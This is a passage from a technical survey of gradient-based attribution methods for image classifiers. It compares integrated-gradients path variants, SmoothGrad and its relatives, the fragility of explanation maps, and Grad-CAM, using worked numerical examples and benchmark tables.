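The darkest-value baseline passes the test because it falls from 0 to −1 along with the pixels, but it fails if the shift varies across the image. When Kindermans and colleagues added a checkerboard pattern to every digit and adjusted the network's biases to cancel it, the pattern appeared in the maps for both baselines.

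They then caused the failure on purpose. Shifting the input by m = s/∇f − x makes gradient times input show a chosen picture s for a digit x, since multiplying x + m by the gradient gives s. They used a drawing of a cat and limited the shift to 0.3 per pixel so that the digit stayed visible. The cat appeared in the maps from gradient times input and from integrated gradients with either baseline.

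The test is less damaging than it sounds because it involves an unstated change of baseline, with 0 meaning black in the first coding and white in the second. Suppose the input is a single pixel x, and the output is 2x in the first network and 2(x + 1) in the second. A white pixel gets an attribution of 2 in the first network, compared with black, and 0 in the second, compared with white, and each attribution is correct for its baseline.

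Tan calls the comparison unfair for this reason and shows that shifting the zero baseline along with the pixels restores the original map. Tan reports that this did not work for a cross-shaped shift, but in principle it should work for any fixed shift. The difference x − x′ stays the same, and so does the gradient at every point on the line if the new biases cancel the shift. Something else must have differed in that experiment.

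Researchers should still say what the baseline looks like as an image, as well as give its numerical value. In Tan's own digit data, pixel values run from −0.42 to 2.82, so a baseline of zeros is dark grey.

### Noise along the straight line

Even with a sensible baseline, the network's gradients may not be meaningful along the path to the input, because few training images look like the images on that path. For example, the image halfway between a black baseline and a photograph is a dim photograph. If the baseline is another photograph, the halfway image is a double exposure.

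*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers a more specific explanation, which is that the straight-line path introduces large shapes and fine texture at the same rate. Networks are very sensitive to fine patterns, so the gradients can become erratic before the object is recognisable, and integrated gradients includes them in its sum.

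Blur IG changes the path by starting from a heavily blurred copy of the photograph and gradually sharpening it, so the intermediate images are blurry instead of dark. The attributions still add up to the difference in the network's output between the two ends. Because the path depends only on the image, the method also keeps linearity, sensitivity (b) and implementation invariance. It does not preserve symmetry, because two pixels with equal values at both ends can take different values in between if their neighbours differ. Kim and colleagues found that its attributions tend to concentrate along the outlines of objects.

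*Guided Integrated Gradients* chooses the path using the network's gradients. At each step it moves the pixels with the smallest gradients towards their final values and holds the others fixed. Sarpong and Commey describe this rule in reverse. A large gradient caused by a brief irregularity along the path may have disappeared by the time its pixel moves. The method satisfies completeness but not linearity, because the path for F + G may differ from the paths for F and G.

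Sarpong and Commey say that Guided IG also loses symmetry, contradicting the original paper's claim that it preserves it. The original claim seems right as long as the algorithm treats ties equally, because two interchangeable features with equal values have equal gradients and so move together.

Independent tests of Guided IG have given conflicting results. Kim and colleagues found it better than the straight line for three networks on ImageNet, but worse for two of them on photographs of pets. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) reports worse deletion scores for Guided IG than for the straight line on all six of its ImageNet networks. Guided IG also took about 20 times as long per step as the straight line, because its steps must run one after another. Blur IG took about six times as long.

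IDGI (important direction gradient integration) keeps the straight line and changes how each step distributes credit. If the output changes by ΔFₖ at step k, and gᵢ is the gradient for feature i there, then

IDGIᵢ = Σₖ ΔFₖ × gᵢ² / Σⱼ gⱼ².

On the flat part of the path, where ordinary integrated gradients accumulates noise, ΔFₖ is close to 0, so each step adds almost nothing. The shares at each step sum to 1, so the attributions sum to exactly F(x) − F(x′) for any number of steps. A feature that never affects the output gets zero attribution, which satisfies sensitivity (b).

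Squaring the gradients breaks linearity, however, which causes serious attribution errors even in a linear model. In the investment example, where the contributions were $105,000 and $10,000, IDGI divides the total in the ratio of 1.05² to 10², which gives about $1,250 to the first investment and $113,750 to the second. These amounts add up to the correct total, but they are split by sensitivity rather than contribution. IDGI also loses the signs. For x₁ − x₂ at (3, 1) with a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives 3 and −1, while IDGI gives 1 to each, although x₂ lowered the output.

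These objections matter less if someone only wants to rank pixels. In the tests by Myana and colleagues, IDGI had better insertion and deletion scores than integrated gradients on all six networks. But it had the lowest overlap of all the methods with the marked objects, because a few pixels received nearly all the attribution.

### Path-sampled integrated gradients

Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, average over baselines too, but they draw them from the line between the original baseline and the input. They prove that this amounts to reweighting the gradients on the same line. A gradient at position α counts only for the baselines that lie before it, and if all positions are equally likely, those are a fraction α of the total. So

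PSIGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ α × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

One weighted sum along the line therefore replaces the random sampling and takes no more gradients than integrated gradients does.

The method still satisfies implementation invariance, sensitivity (b), linearity and symmetry, but not completeness. Its attributions add up to F(x) minus the average output along the straight line from the baseline to the input. For F(x) = x₁x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), each feature gets 1 instead of the 1.5 it gets from integrated gradients. The total is 2 because the output is 3 at the input and averages 1 along the line.

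Kamalov and colleagues prove that if every gradient contains independent random noise, the weighting cuts the variance of the attributions to a third. Their simulations match this, with ratios between 0.334 and 0.339, but they used three functions of three variables with artificial noise added to the gradients, and did not test a trained network.

The reduction is also less useful than it sounds. In a linear function, the weighting halves every attribution but reduces the typical size of the noise only to about 58% of what it was (the square root of a third), so the noise grows relative to the signal. Saturation makes this worse. For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the attribution falls from 1 to 0.25, because the output rises only in the first half of the path, where the weights are small. The largest weights are at the end of the path, where the output of many image networks is flat and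 where Miglani and colleagues found mostly noise.

### Spectral integrated gradients

Kim and colleagues build the image from coarse to fine without blurring it. They take the difference between the input and the baseline as a grid of numbers and apply the singular value decomposition, which writes the grid as a sum of simple patterns. Each pattern is a column of numbers u multiplied by a row of numbers v, and its singular value σ gives its strength. The path is

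γ(α) = x′ + Σᵢ φᵢ(α) σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ,

where φᵢ rises from 0 to 1 and starts earlier for stronger patterns. In photographs, the strong patterns mostly contain large shapes and the weak ones contain texture and noise. An overlap setting controls how many patterns grow at once. At its maximum of 1 the path becomes the straight line, and Kim and colleagues use 0.4.

The path depends only on the image and the baseline, so completeness, linearity, sensitivity (b) and implementation invariance all hold. Kim and colleagues also prove that if rotating an image by 90 degrees never changes the output, rotating the image rotates the attribution map. The method violates the 2017 symmetry axiom, which is a different property. Take a two-by-two image with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1) and a black baseline. The two right-hand pixels both end at 1, but after the first pattern their values are 1.17 and 0.72. If the output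 is the product of these two pixels, the upper one gets an attribution of 0.28 and the lower one 0.72, whereas the straight-line path gives each 0.5.

The measured gains are large. The figures below are insertion scores minus deletion scores on ImageNet, where higher is better:

| Path | ResNet18 | VGG16 | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.159 | 0.240 | 0.192 |
| Guided IG | 0.251 | 0.281 | 0.303 |
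| Blur IG | 0.312 | 0.326 | 0.347 |
| Spectral | 0.342 | 0.374 | 0.378 |

Kim and colleagues ran these tests themselves, but with metrics designed by others, and they added several of a different kind. The spectral path also came first on two tests that remove pixels. One guards against the shape of the removed area giving away the class, and the other retrains the network after the removal. The pixel with the highest attribution fell on the object in 67% of cases, against 65% for Blur IG, a small difference. The spectral path took 16% longer to compute than the straight line.

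The spectral path doesn't always score highest. With ResNet18, Blur IG scored higher on photographs of pets (0.546 against 0.521) and flowers (0.263 against 0.253). In a small study of text classification, the spectral path came close to the straight line's performance only when the overlap was large, which made the two paths nearly the same. This is unsurprising, since the strongest patterns in a grid of word vectors aren't necessarily the most meaningful.

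### Entropy-regularized integrated gradients

Myana and colleagues modify IDGI by passing the squared gradients through a softmax:

ERIGᵢ = Σₖ ΔFₖ × exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ).

The temperature τ controls how evenly the features share each change in output. A very high temperature gives every feature nearly the same share, and a very low one gives almost all of the change to the feature with the largest gradient. Myana and colleagues use τ = 3. Of all the divisions that put a required amount of weight on features with large gradients, the softmax is the most even, meaning it has the highest entropy.

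The shares are never negative and sum to 1, so the method satisfies completeness. But an exponential is never zero, so the method violates sensitivity (b). With gradients of 1 and 0 and τ = 3, the shares are 58% and 42%, so a feature the network ignores gets 42% of the change. The method also violates linearity, as IDGI does.

Most of the evaluation uses established metrics. The method's average lead on insertion, deletion and a related score was 0.44%, which is no real improvement. Its overlap with marked objects was on average about 28% better than that of the next-best method. For ResNet101, the overlap was 0.162, against 0.129 for SmoothGrad and 0.078 for integrated gradients. The method was on average about 55 times better than the next best on measures of how much the map changes when the image changes slightly. It also did far better on two measures of noise that Myana and colleagues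 adapted from image processing.

The stability figure needs some caution, because a map that gave every pixel the same share would be extremely stable and explain nothing. The method comes close to this when the gradients are small compared with the temperature, since all the exponentials are then close to 1. The small remaining differences between pixels follow the squared gradients, which may be why the ranking scores are so close to those of IDGI. The better overlap with objects is stronger evidence because a uniform map could not achieve it, although a network may also have good reasons to use the background.

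The new weighting does not settle the choice of baseline either. Myana and colleagues tried twelve baselines with two networks. Replacing a black baseline with Gaussian noise left the attributions' overlap with objects almost unchanged for ResNet101 (0.162 to 0.158) but cut it by three quarters for the transformer EVA-02 (0.132 to 0.032).

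## SmoothGrad: averaging gradients over noisy copies

Gradient maps of photographs are usually grainy, with bright pixels scattered over areas that look irrelevant. Smilkov and colleagues developed SmoothGrad to remove this grain. In one experiment, they added a tiny amount of random noise to an image and moved in small steps from the original to the noisy version. The two versions looked identical to a person, and the network classified every image along the way correctly. But the derivatives for one pixel's red, green and blue values varied widely, even relative to the largest derivative anywhere in the image.

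They left two explanations open. The grain may be an artefact of meaningless local variations in slope. Or the scattered pixels may be central to how the network decides, in which case a smoother map hides some of what matters to the decision. Eight years later, *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) calls the question uncertain.

### Shattered gradients

*The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) studied how the jumps in a ReLU network's gradient build up with depth. The authors used untrained networks with one input and 200 units per layer, and computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced input values. Neighbouring values had similar gradients in a network with one hidden layer, but with 24 layers the gradients looked like white noise, so the gradient at one value was almost no help in predicting the gradient at the next.

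They proved that the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs, taken L layers below the output, is 1/2ᴸ. The gradient is a sum over paths through the network, and a path contributes only if all its units are active. A typical input activates half the units in each layer, and two typical inputs both activate a quarter of them. This means 1/2ᴸ of the paths are active for one input and 1/4ᴸ are active for both, so only 1/2ᴸ of the paths active for one input are also active for the other, or about one in a thousand when L is 10.

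Residual networks, in which each layer adds to its input instead of replacing it, preserve much more of the correlation. If they also use batch normalization, which rescales the activations, the correlation falls only in proportion to 1/√L.

The proof applies to networks with random weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect the effect to weaken during training. The proof explains why deep networks have erratic gradients before training, but not how erratic the gradients of a trained classifier remain. The measurement by Smilkov and colleagues shows that the gradients of at least one trained network were still quite erratic.

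### The method and its settings

SmoothGrad averages the input gradient over n noisy copies of the image:

SG(x) = (1/n) Σₖ ∇S_c(x + εₖ),

where each εₖ contains independent Gaussian noise for every pixel, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The procedure is:

1. Choose the class score S_c, the noise level σ and the number of copies n.
2. Add fresh noise to the image n times.
3. Run a forward and a backward pass on each copy.
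4. Average the n gradients, keeping their signs.
5. Convert the result to a picture, as for any gradient map.

Smilkov and colleagues got the best attribution maps with noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, though the ideal level varied from image to image. They saw little change beyond 50 copies. The random error of an average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of copies, so 50 copies reduce it to about 14% of the error for one copy, and halving that would take 200. With 50 copies, SmoothGrad needs 50 times as much computation as the input gradient.

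Smilkov et al. evaluated SmoothGrad visually, because they had no correct maps to compare with. After inspecting 200 random images, they judged its maps consistently more coherent than those of the plain gradient and integrated gradients. The improvement was greatest for objects on a uniform background. In a few images with two objects, SmoothGrad also seemed to separate the objects best. The same averaging made the maps from integrated gradients and guided backpropagation look better.

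"Coherent" here meant that the highlights were on the object and not on the background. This standard is doubtful for any network that relies on the background, as in the earlier example of boats and water.

### The gradient of a blurred model

SmoothGrad has an exact interpretation. Let S_σ(x) be the average score over all noisy copies of x, which is a blurred version of the original score. Then

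∇S_σ(x) = ∇E[S(x + ε)] = E[∇S(x + ε)],

because the derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives. The right-hand side is what SmoothGrad estimates, so SmoothGrad computes the ordinary input gradient of the blurred model. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks*, derive this from the mathematics of smoothing functions and prove that the estimate converges as n grows. More copies remove the randomness, but σ alone determines which blurred model the map describes.

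The identity holds only if the gradients keep their signs until after the averaging. Take f(x) = |x|, whose derivative is −1 to the left of zero and +1 to the right. At x = 0 the signed average is 0, which is the slope of the blurred function at its minimum. Averaging absolute values gives 1 there and everywhere else, the same as for the straight line f(x) = x. Averaging absolute values also removes much less grain, because positive and negative fluctuations cannot cancel.

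The blurred model helps with saturation only if the noise is large enough. In the earlier example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the gradient is 1 below x = 1 and 0 above it. The smoothed gradient is therefore the probability that noise moves x below 1, which is about 0.16 for σ = 1 and 0.02 for σ = 0.5. If x ranges from 0 to 2, the recommended noise of 10% to 20% of the range gives a σ of 0.2 to 0.4, and the smoothed gradient is at most about 0.006.

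Noise large enough to reach the sloped part of the function also changes the function. With σ = 1, the blurred model's output at x = 2 is about 0.92 instead of 1, and its slope at x = 0 is 0.84 instead of 1. Noise does less to overcome saturation when a feature is spread over many pixels. If x were the average of 100 pixels, independent noise with σ = 1 on each pixel would typically move x by only about 0.1.

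### Squares, variances and noisy weights

Squared SmoothGrad averages the squares of the gradients, and VarGrad takes their variance over the noisy copies. Suppose two noisy copies give pixel A the gradients 1 and 3, and pixel B the gradients −2 and 2. Squared SmoothGrad then gives A a score of 5 and B a score of 4, while VarGrad gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 4.

| Method | Pixel A | Pixel B |
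|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 2 | 0 |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 5 | 4 |
| VarGrad | 1 | 4 |

The average square equals the variance plus the square of the average, so squared SmoothGrad equals VarGrad plus the square of SmoothGrad. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes both variants as ways to reduce noise, which is odd for VarGrad because it keeps only the fluctuations that SmoothGrad averages away. A linear model's gradient is constant, so VarGrad gives every feature a score of 0, including both investments in the earlier example.

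Squaring does prevent gradients of opposite sign from cancelling. In the earlier example of F = 2x − x² at x = 1, the gradients of −2ε average to zero, but their squares average to 4σ², so squared SmoothGrad shows that x matters. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, note more generally that averaging signed gradients over symmetric noise cancels the contribution of the part of the function that is the same on both sides of the input. However, squared SmoothGrad doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers the score. Both squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad did well in experiments that retrain the network without the highest-ranked pixels.

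In *NoiseGrad*, Bykov, Hedström and colleagues (2021) add noise to the network's weights instead of the image. They multiply each weight by a random number close to 1, compute the gradient, and average over many draws. They reason that changing the weights shifts the boundary between classes, which has much the same effect as shifting the image relative to it. Their FusionGrad combines both kinds of noise, so 10 draws of the weights with 50 noisy images each would take 500 backward passes.

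Bykov and colleagues report that NoiseGrad and FusionGrad did significantly better than the other methods they tested. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), who propose a rival method in *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*, found that NoiseGrad took much more computation without substantially improving the pictures.

### Noise outside the pixel range

Zhou, Wang and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad's noise produces impossible pixel values, such as ones darker than black. They tested 1,000 ImageNet photographs with 20% noise and 50 copies each. Impossible values appeared for every photograph and made up 12.6% of all the noisy pixel values.

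AdaptGrad gives each pixel its own noise level, σ, based on the distance from the pixel's value to the nearer end of the range. At the recommended setting, σ is that distance divided by about 2.24. On a scale from 0 to 1, a mid-grey pixel gets a σ of 0.22, a pixel at 0.9 gets 0.045, and a fully black or white pixel gets no noise.

AdaptGrad's maps look cleaner in the paper's examples and score higher on sparseness, a measure of how concentrated a map is. For the network VGG16, the scores were 0.561 for AdaptGrad, 0.542 for the plain gradient and 0.533 for SmoothGrad. However, a map can score high on sparseness while highlighting the wrong pixels.

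The theoretical argument is weaker. Zhou, Wang and colleagues define "inherent noise" as the probability of leaving the valid range, so a method that stays in range has little of it by definition. This definition doesn't show that the out-of-range values caused the grain. A noisy photograph is also unlike the training data, even when every pixel is valid.

AdaptGrad also has very little effect where most pixels are at one end of the range, as in white digits on black. In two checks on handwritten digits, its values were 0.0203 and 0.3480, almost the same as the plain gradient's 0.0209 and 0.3483. Because the noise levels depend on the image, each image gets its own blurred model, which makes maps of different images harder to compare.

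### Choosing the noise level

The choice of σ can reverse the ranking of two features. Let f = x₁ + 0.3 sin(10x₂). At the point (0, 0), the plain gradient is 1 for x₁ and 3 for x₂. Averaging over noise leaves the 1 unchanged and multiplies the 3 by exp(−50σ²). The result for x₂ is 1.82 at σ = 0.1, which ranks it first, and 0.41 at σ = 0.2, which ranks it second. If the features range over an interval of length 1, both noise levels are within the recommended 10% to 20% of that range.

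Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour describe SmoothGrad as a band-pass filter on ripples in the score. A ripple's frequency is how quickly the score oscillates as a pixel's value changes, not how fine the pattern in the image is. Taking the gradient amplifies ripples in proportion to their frequency, while averaging over noisy copies suppresses the fast ones. The map therefore mostly shows ripples in one band of frequencies, which σ determines. Mehrpanah and colleagues warn that users may keep adjusting σ until the map shows what they think it should.

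They develop the theory mainly for squared SmoothGrad, but it doesn't hold there as stated. In the example, the average squared derivative for x₂ is 5.1 with σ = 0.1 and 4.5 with σ = 0.2. Adding more noise never brings it below 4.5, because squares can't cancel. The ripple therefore still gives x₂ a higher score than x₁, whose average squared derivative is 1.

Their two remedies are for squared SmoothGrad. One chooses the noise level whose frequency band best matches the network's own frequencies, either for each image or for a whole dataset. The other, SpectralLens, averages the maps over many noise levels. In a deletion test on ImageNet, which removes the highest-ranked pixels first and where lower scores are better, neither remedy beat the usual 10% noise:

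| Method | Deletion score |
|---|---|
| SmoothGrad, 10% noise | 0.179 |
| Squared SmoothGrad, 10% noise | 0.157 |
| Squared SmoothGrad, noise chosen per image | 0.187 |
| SpectralLens | 0.169 |

They report that the per-image choice adapted better to a dataset of food photographs. The stronger argument for a fixed rule is that it stops people from choosing whichever map they like.

### Maps that change while the prediction stays the same

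Because the derivatives are erratic, two nearly identical images can also have very different maps. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) randomly raised or lowered every pixel of 512 ImageNet photographs by up to 8 brightness levels. This is about 3% of the usual range of 0 to 255, well below the noise that SmoothGrad adds. The predicted classes stayed the same, but on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels stayed in the top 1,000, whether the map came from the input gradient, integrated gradients or DeepLIFT.

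That figure understates how stable the maps look, because random changes did not substantially alter their overall shape. Changes designed to alter the map had a much larger effect and could move the highlights to a different part of the picture. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to disturb.

When the input changes by a small amount δ, the gradient changes by approximately Hδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. A linear model has H = 0, so its gradient map never changes. Ghorbani and colleagues found that in a network, the direction that most changes the map is generally different from the direction that most changes the prediction, which is why the map can change while the prediction doesn't.

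The function max(x₁, x₂) shows this with two features. Its gradient is (1, 0) at (1, 0.99) and (0, 1) at (1, 1.01). The output rises by only 0.01 between these inputs, but all the importance moves to the other feature. Both gradients are correct. Ghorbani and colleagues stress that the gradient accurately measures the network's sensitivity at each input, and that this sensitivity itself changes abruptly.

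In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) give a geometric explanation. Inputs with the same score form a surface, like a contour line on a map, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. If the surface bends sharply, a short step along it changes the gradient's direction but not the score. The contour line of max(x₁, x₂) has a right-angled corner where x₁ = x₂, and the contours of ReLU networks have many such corners.

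To get a bound, they replace each ReLU with a softplus, log(1 + exp(βz))/β, which rounds off the corner. A large β keeps it sharp and a small β makes it gentle. If d is the length of the shortest route along the surface between two inputs, the direction of the gradient changes by at most

|λ| × d ≤ β × C × d,

where λ is the largest curvature on the surface near the inputs and C depends on the weights. Lowering β therefore lowers the limit on how much the map can change. The guarantee may still be weak, because C can be large and two similar images can be far apart along the surface.

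### How far smoothing helps

SmoothGrad also makes the gradient change gradually where the function has a corner. For max(x₁, x₂) with σ = 0.1, the smoothed gradient is (0.53, 0.47) at (1, 0.99) and (0.47, 0.53) at (1, 1.01), so the map barely changes between the two inputs.

Dombrowski and colleagues tested smoothing on photographs altered almost invisibly to produce a misleading map. Lowering the softplus parameter β to about 1 recovered the original maps, and so did increasing SmoothGrad's noise. Someone who knows that smoothing is in use can still manipulate the maps from both methods, but both were substantially more robust than the unsmoothed methods. Softplus smoothing needs one backward pass, compared with the 10 to 50 that SmoothGrad typically takes.

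They proved that the two kinds of smoothing are equivalent only for a single ReLU unit, with noise from a distribution that closely resembles a Gaussian. For deeper networks, they only observed that the maps look similar. Softplus smoothing also changes the network's activations, so the map explains a different network from the one that was trained. With β = 1, a unit whose input is 0 outputs 0.69 instead of 0, and such differences can accumulate from layer to layer.

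The alternative is to train a smoother network. Smilkov and colleagues found that adding noise to the training images made the maps less grainy, and that combining this with SmoothGrad worked best. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) trained networks that differed only in the sharpness of their softplus units. They measured grain by the map's average spatial frequency, which is higher for finer patterns. On three image datasets, sharper units produced grainier gradients.

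The next table gives the average frequency for networks trained on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, and for two standard ImageNet networks. The values are comparable only between networks with the same architecture and dataset.

| Network | Input gradient | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, ReLU | 0.390 | 0.286 |
| Convolutional, softplus | 0.202 | 0.196 |
| ResNet50 | 0.263 | 0.247 |
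| ViT-B16 (a transformer) | 0.222 | 0.221 |

The experiment supports the view that the grain comes from the network rather than from the way the map is computed, but it doesn't show that the grain matters to the predictions. A tiny, rapid ripple in the score, like the earlier one in the training loss, can dominate the slope while barely affecting the output. Averaging the grain away is therefore reasonable for someone studying visible changes to the input, but not for someone studying infinitesimal ones.

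Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues use the difference between the two columns to estimate how far SmoothGrad departs from the original network. The estimate is large for the ReLU network (0.104) and negligible for the transformer (0.001). But rotating a map would leave its average frequency unchanged, so a small difference doesn't prove that the two maps highlight the same pixels.

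## Grad-CAM: weighting feature maps by their gradients

The input gradient, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad all follow the derivative back to the pixels. Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) stops at a convolutional layer. It finds which of that layer's feature maps raise the class score and shows where in the image those maps are active. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) wanted maps that change with the class, unlike those of guided backpropagation, and that work on existing networks without retraining.

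### Why stop at the last convolutional layer

Late layers respond to larger patterns than early ones. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that many convolutional units act as object detectors, even though the training labels don't include the objects' locations.

A feature map also keeps the layout of the image, so its top left cell responds to the top left of the photograph. Many networks follow the convolutional layers with fully connected ones, which mix all positions together. In these networks, the final convolutional layer is therefore the last one whose units can respond to something like an object and still correspond to a place in the image. The derivative with respect to this layer also passes through fewer layers (three in VGG-16), so it should be less affected by the jumps that build up with depth.

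Grad-CAM's heatmap is coarse because it has the same resolution as the feature maps. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 produces maps of 14 by 14 cells, so each cell corresponds to a block of 16 by 16 pixels in a 224 by 224 photograph.

Earlier layers have finer grids, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM's maps became steadily worse when computed from layers closer to the input. In a 200-layer residual network, Grad-CAM located the cat and the dog from any block in the last group of layers, but failed in earlier groups. The researchers based these findings on a few example pictures.

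### The steps

Let Aₖ(i, j) be the activation of feature map k at position (i, j), and let Z be the number of positions. Grad-CAM explains the score S_c of class c as follows.

1. Run the image forward and store the feature maps of the chosen layer.
2. Run the backward pass from S_c to that layer, which gives ∂S_c/∂Aₖ(i, j) for every map and position.
3. Average the derivatives over all positions to get one weight per map: αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S_c/∂Aₖ(i, j).
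4. Multiply each map by its weight, add up the results and set negative values to zero: L_c = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ).
5. Enlarge L_c to the size of the image and rescale it for display.

Suppose a layer has two 2 × 2 feature maps. A₁ has a 4 at the top left and zeros elsewhere, and the derivative of the score with respect to each of its cells is 0.5. A₂ has a 2 at the bottom right and zeros elsewhere, and the derivative of the score with respect to each of its cells is −1. The weights are then 0.5 and −1.

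| Position | A₁ | A₂ | 0.5A₁ − A₂ | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |

Only the top left remains. If A₁ responds to cat ears and A₂ to dog snouts, the map for "cat" highlights the ears and leaves out the snout, because the snout lowered the "cat" score.

Averaging changes nothing in this example because each map's derivative is the same at every position. When fully connected layers follow, the derivatives usually vary across positions, and a single weight per map discards that variation. Enlarging the heatmap adds no information. The usual method, bilinear interpolation, fills the space between neighbouring cells with graded values, so the heatmap's soft edges come from the interpolation and not from the network.

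### What the ReLU does

Selvaraju and colleagues keep only positive values because they want the features that support the class. Their description of the positive locations as "pixels whose intensity should be increased" is misleading, because the map contains hidden activations multiplied by average derivatives and can't show whether brightening a pixel would raise the score. For example, a black ball can produce a strong positive value even if brightening it would make it disappear.

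When Selvaraju and colleagues left out the ReLU, the error in locating objects rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. They explain that negative values indicate confusion with other classes in the image. Rescaling the map may also be responsible. To draw a box, they keep the cells above 15% of the map's maximum, and a negative cell never passes that threshold, with or without a ReLU. But if software first rescales the map to run from 0 to 1, the example's values of 2, 0, 0 and −2 become 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and three of the four cells pass instead of one.

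Reversing the sign of the derivatives gives a map of the evidence against a class. In the example, the weights become −0.5 and 1, and only the bottom right remains. Selvaraju and colleagues call this a counterfactual explanation because removing the highlighted regions should make the network more confident in the class.

The weights can be informative even without drawing a map. Selvaraju and colleagues combined them with a method that names units by the concepts they respond to. For a photograph that the network classified as a bookstore, the units with the highest weights responded to books and shelves, while the units with the lowest weights responded to things like sky, roads and cars.

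### Class activation mapping as a special case

Grad-CAM generalises class activation mapping (CAM), which Zhou and colleagues developed for networks that end in global average pooling. Such a network replaces each feature map with its average, Fₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j), and computes the class score as a weighted sum of the averages, with no fully connected layers in between:

S_c = Σₖ wₖFₖ.

Substituting the definition of Fₖ and changing the order of the sums gives

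S_c = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Σₖ wₖAₖ(i, j).

The inner sum, M_c(i, j) = Σₖ wₖAₖ(i, j), is the class activation map. It needs no derivatives, because the weights wₖ are already in the network's last layer.

Grad-CAM gives the same map for this kind of network. Each activation Aₖ(i, j) enters the score only through the average Fₖ, so its derivative is wₖ/Z at every position. The average of these derivatives is also wₖ/Z, so

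Σₖ αₖAₖ = M_c/Z.

The Grad-CAM map before the ReLU is therefore the CAM map divided by the number of positions, and this constant disappears when the map is rescaled. (Zhou and colleagues define the pooling as a sum instead of an average, in which case the two maps are equal.)

The 2-by-2 example matches a network with w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −4. The feature maps average 1 and 0.5, so the score is 2 × 1 − 4 × 0.5 = 0. CAM gives 8 at the top left and −8 at the bottom right, and Grad-CAM gives a quarter of these values, 2 and −2.

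For these networks, the Grad-CAM values before the ReLU also add up to the score, apart from any bias. Each cell's value is then its exact contribution compared with a baseline of zero activations. After the ReLU, the values may no longer add up to the score. In the example, the final map has a bright spot of 2 although the score is 0. If the network has more layers after the feature maps, the values generally don't add up to the score even before the ReLU, and the weights are only what Selvaraju and colleagues call a "partial linearization" of the rest of the network.

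CAM requires changes to most networks. Zhou and colleagues removed the fully connected layers from VGGnet, added a convolutional layer and global average pooling, and trained the modified network further on 1.3 million images. Its classification error rose from 31.2% to 33.4%. For AlexNet, the error rose from 42.6% to 51.1%, and adding two more convolutional layers reduced it to 44.9%.

The changes made object localization more accurate. Maps from the original GoogLeNet, which has a final grid of 7 by 7 cells, located objects with an error of 60.1%. A modified version with a 14-by-14 grid reduced the error to 56.4%, although it was worse at classification.

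Grad-CAM needs no such changes, and it can explain any output that has a derivative with respect to the feature maps. Selvaraju and colleagues applied it to a network for visual question answering on photographs. When the question was about the colour of a fire hydrant, the network's output was "red", and the map for that answer highlighted the hydrant's red lower part. The map for "yellow" highlighted the hydrant's yellow cap.

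### Guided Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM's coarse map can show that the network relied on the cat, but not which details led it to predict "tiger cat" rather than another breed. Guided Grad-CAM adds detail by enlarging the map to the size of the image and multiplying it, pixel by pixel, by the guided backpropagation map.

Suppose guided backpropagation gives a value of 3 to a pixel on the cat's ear and to another on the dog's ear, and the Grad-CAM map for "cat" is 0.9 at the first and 0 at the second. Multiplying the two maps gives 2.7 and 0, so the dog disappears from the combined map. In an example from Selvaraju and colleagues, the combined map for "tiger cat" shows the cat's stripes, ears and eyes.

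Guided backpropagation outlines whatever is in the image, so its product with Grad-CAM depends on the class almost only through Grad-CAM. Stripes in the combined map are therefore weak evidence that the network used stripes, because multiplying the photograph itself by the same Grad-CAM map would show them too.

### How well the maps locate objects

Selvaraju and colleagues first tested whether Grad-CAM could locate objects in the ImageNet validation images, using a network trained without bounding boxes. They computed the map for the network's predicted class, kept the cells above 15% of the maximum and drew a box around the largest connected region. A prediction counted as correct only if the class was right and the box sufficiently overlapped the marked object.

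The table gives the results for the most likely class. The last column, calculated from the two before it, is the share of wrong boxes among correctly classified images. c-MWP (contrastive marginal winning probability) is another method, which passes probabilities backwards through the network.

| Method, on VGG-16 | Classification error | Localization error | Wrong boxes when the class is right |
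|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 30.38% | 56.51% | 38% |
| CAM (modified network) | 33.40% | 57.20% | 36% |
| Input gradient | 30.38% | 61.12% | 44% |
| c-MWP | 30.38% | 70.92% | 58% |

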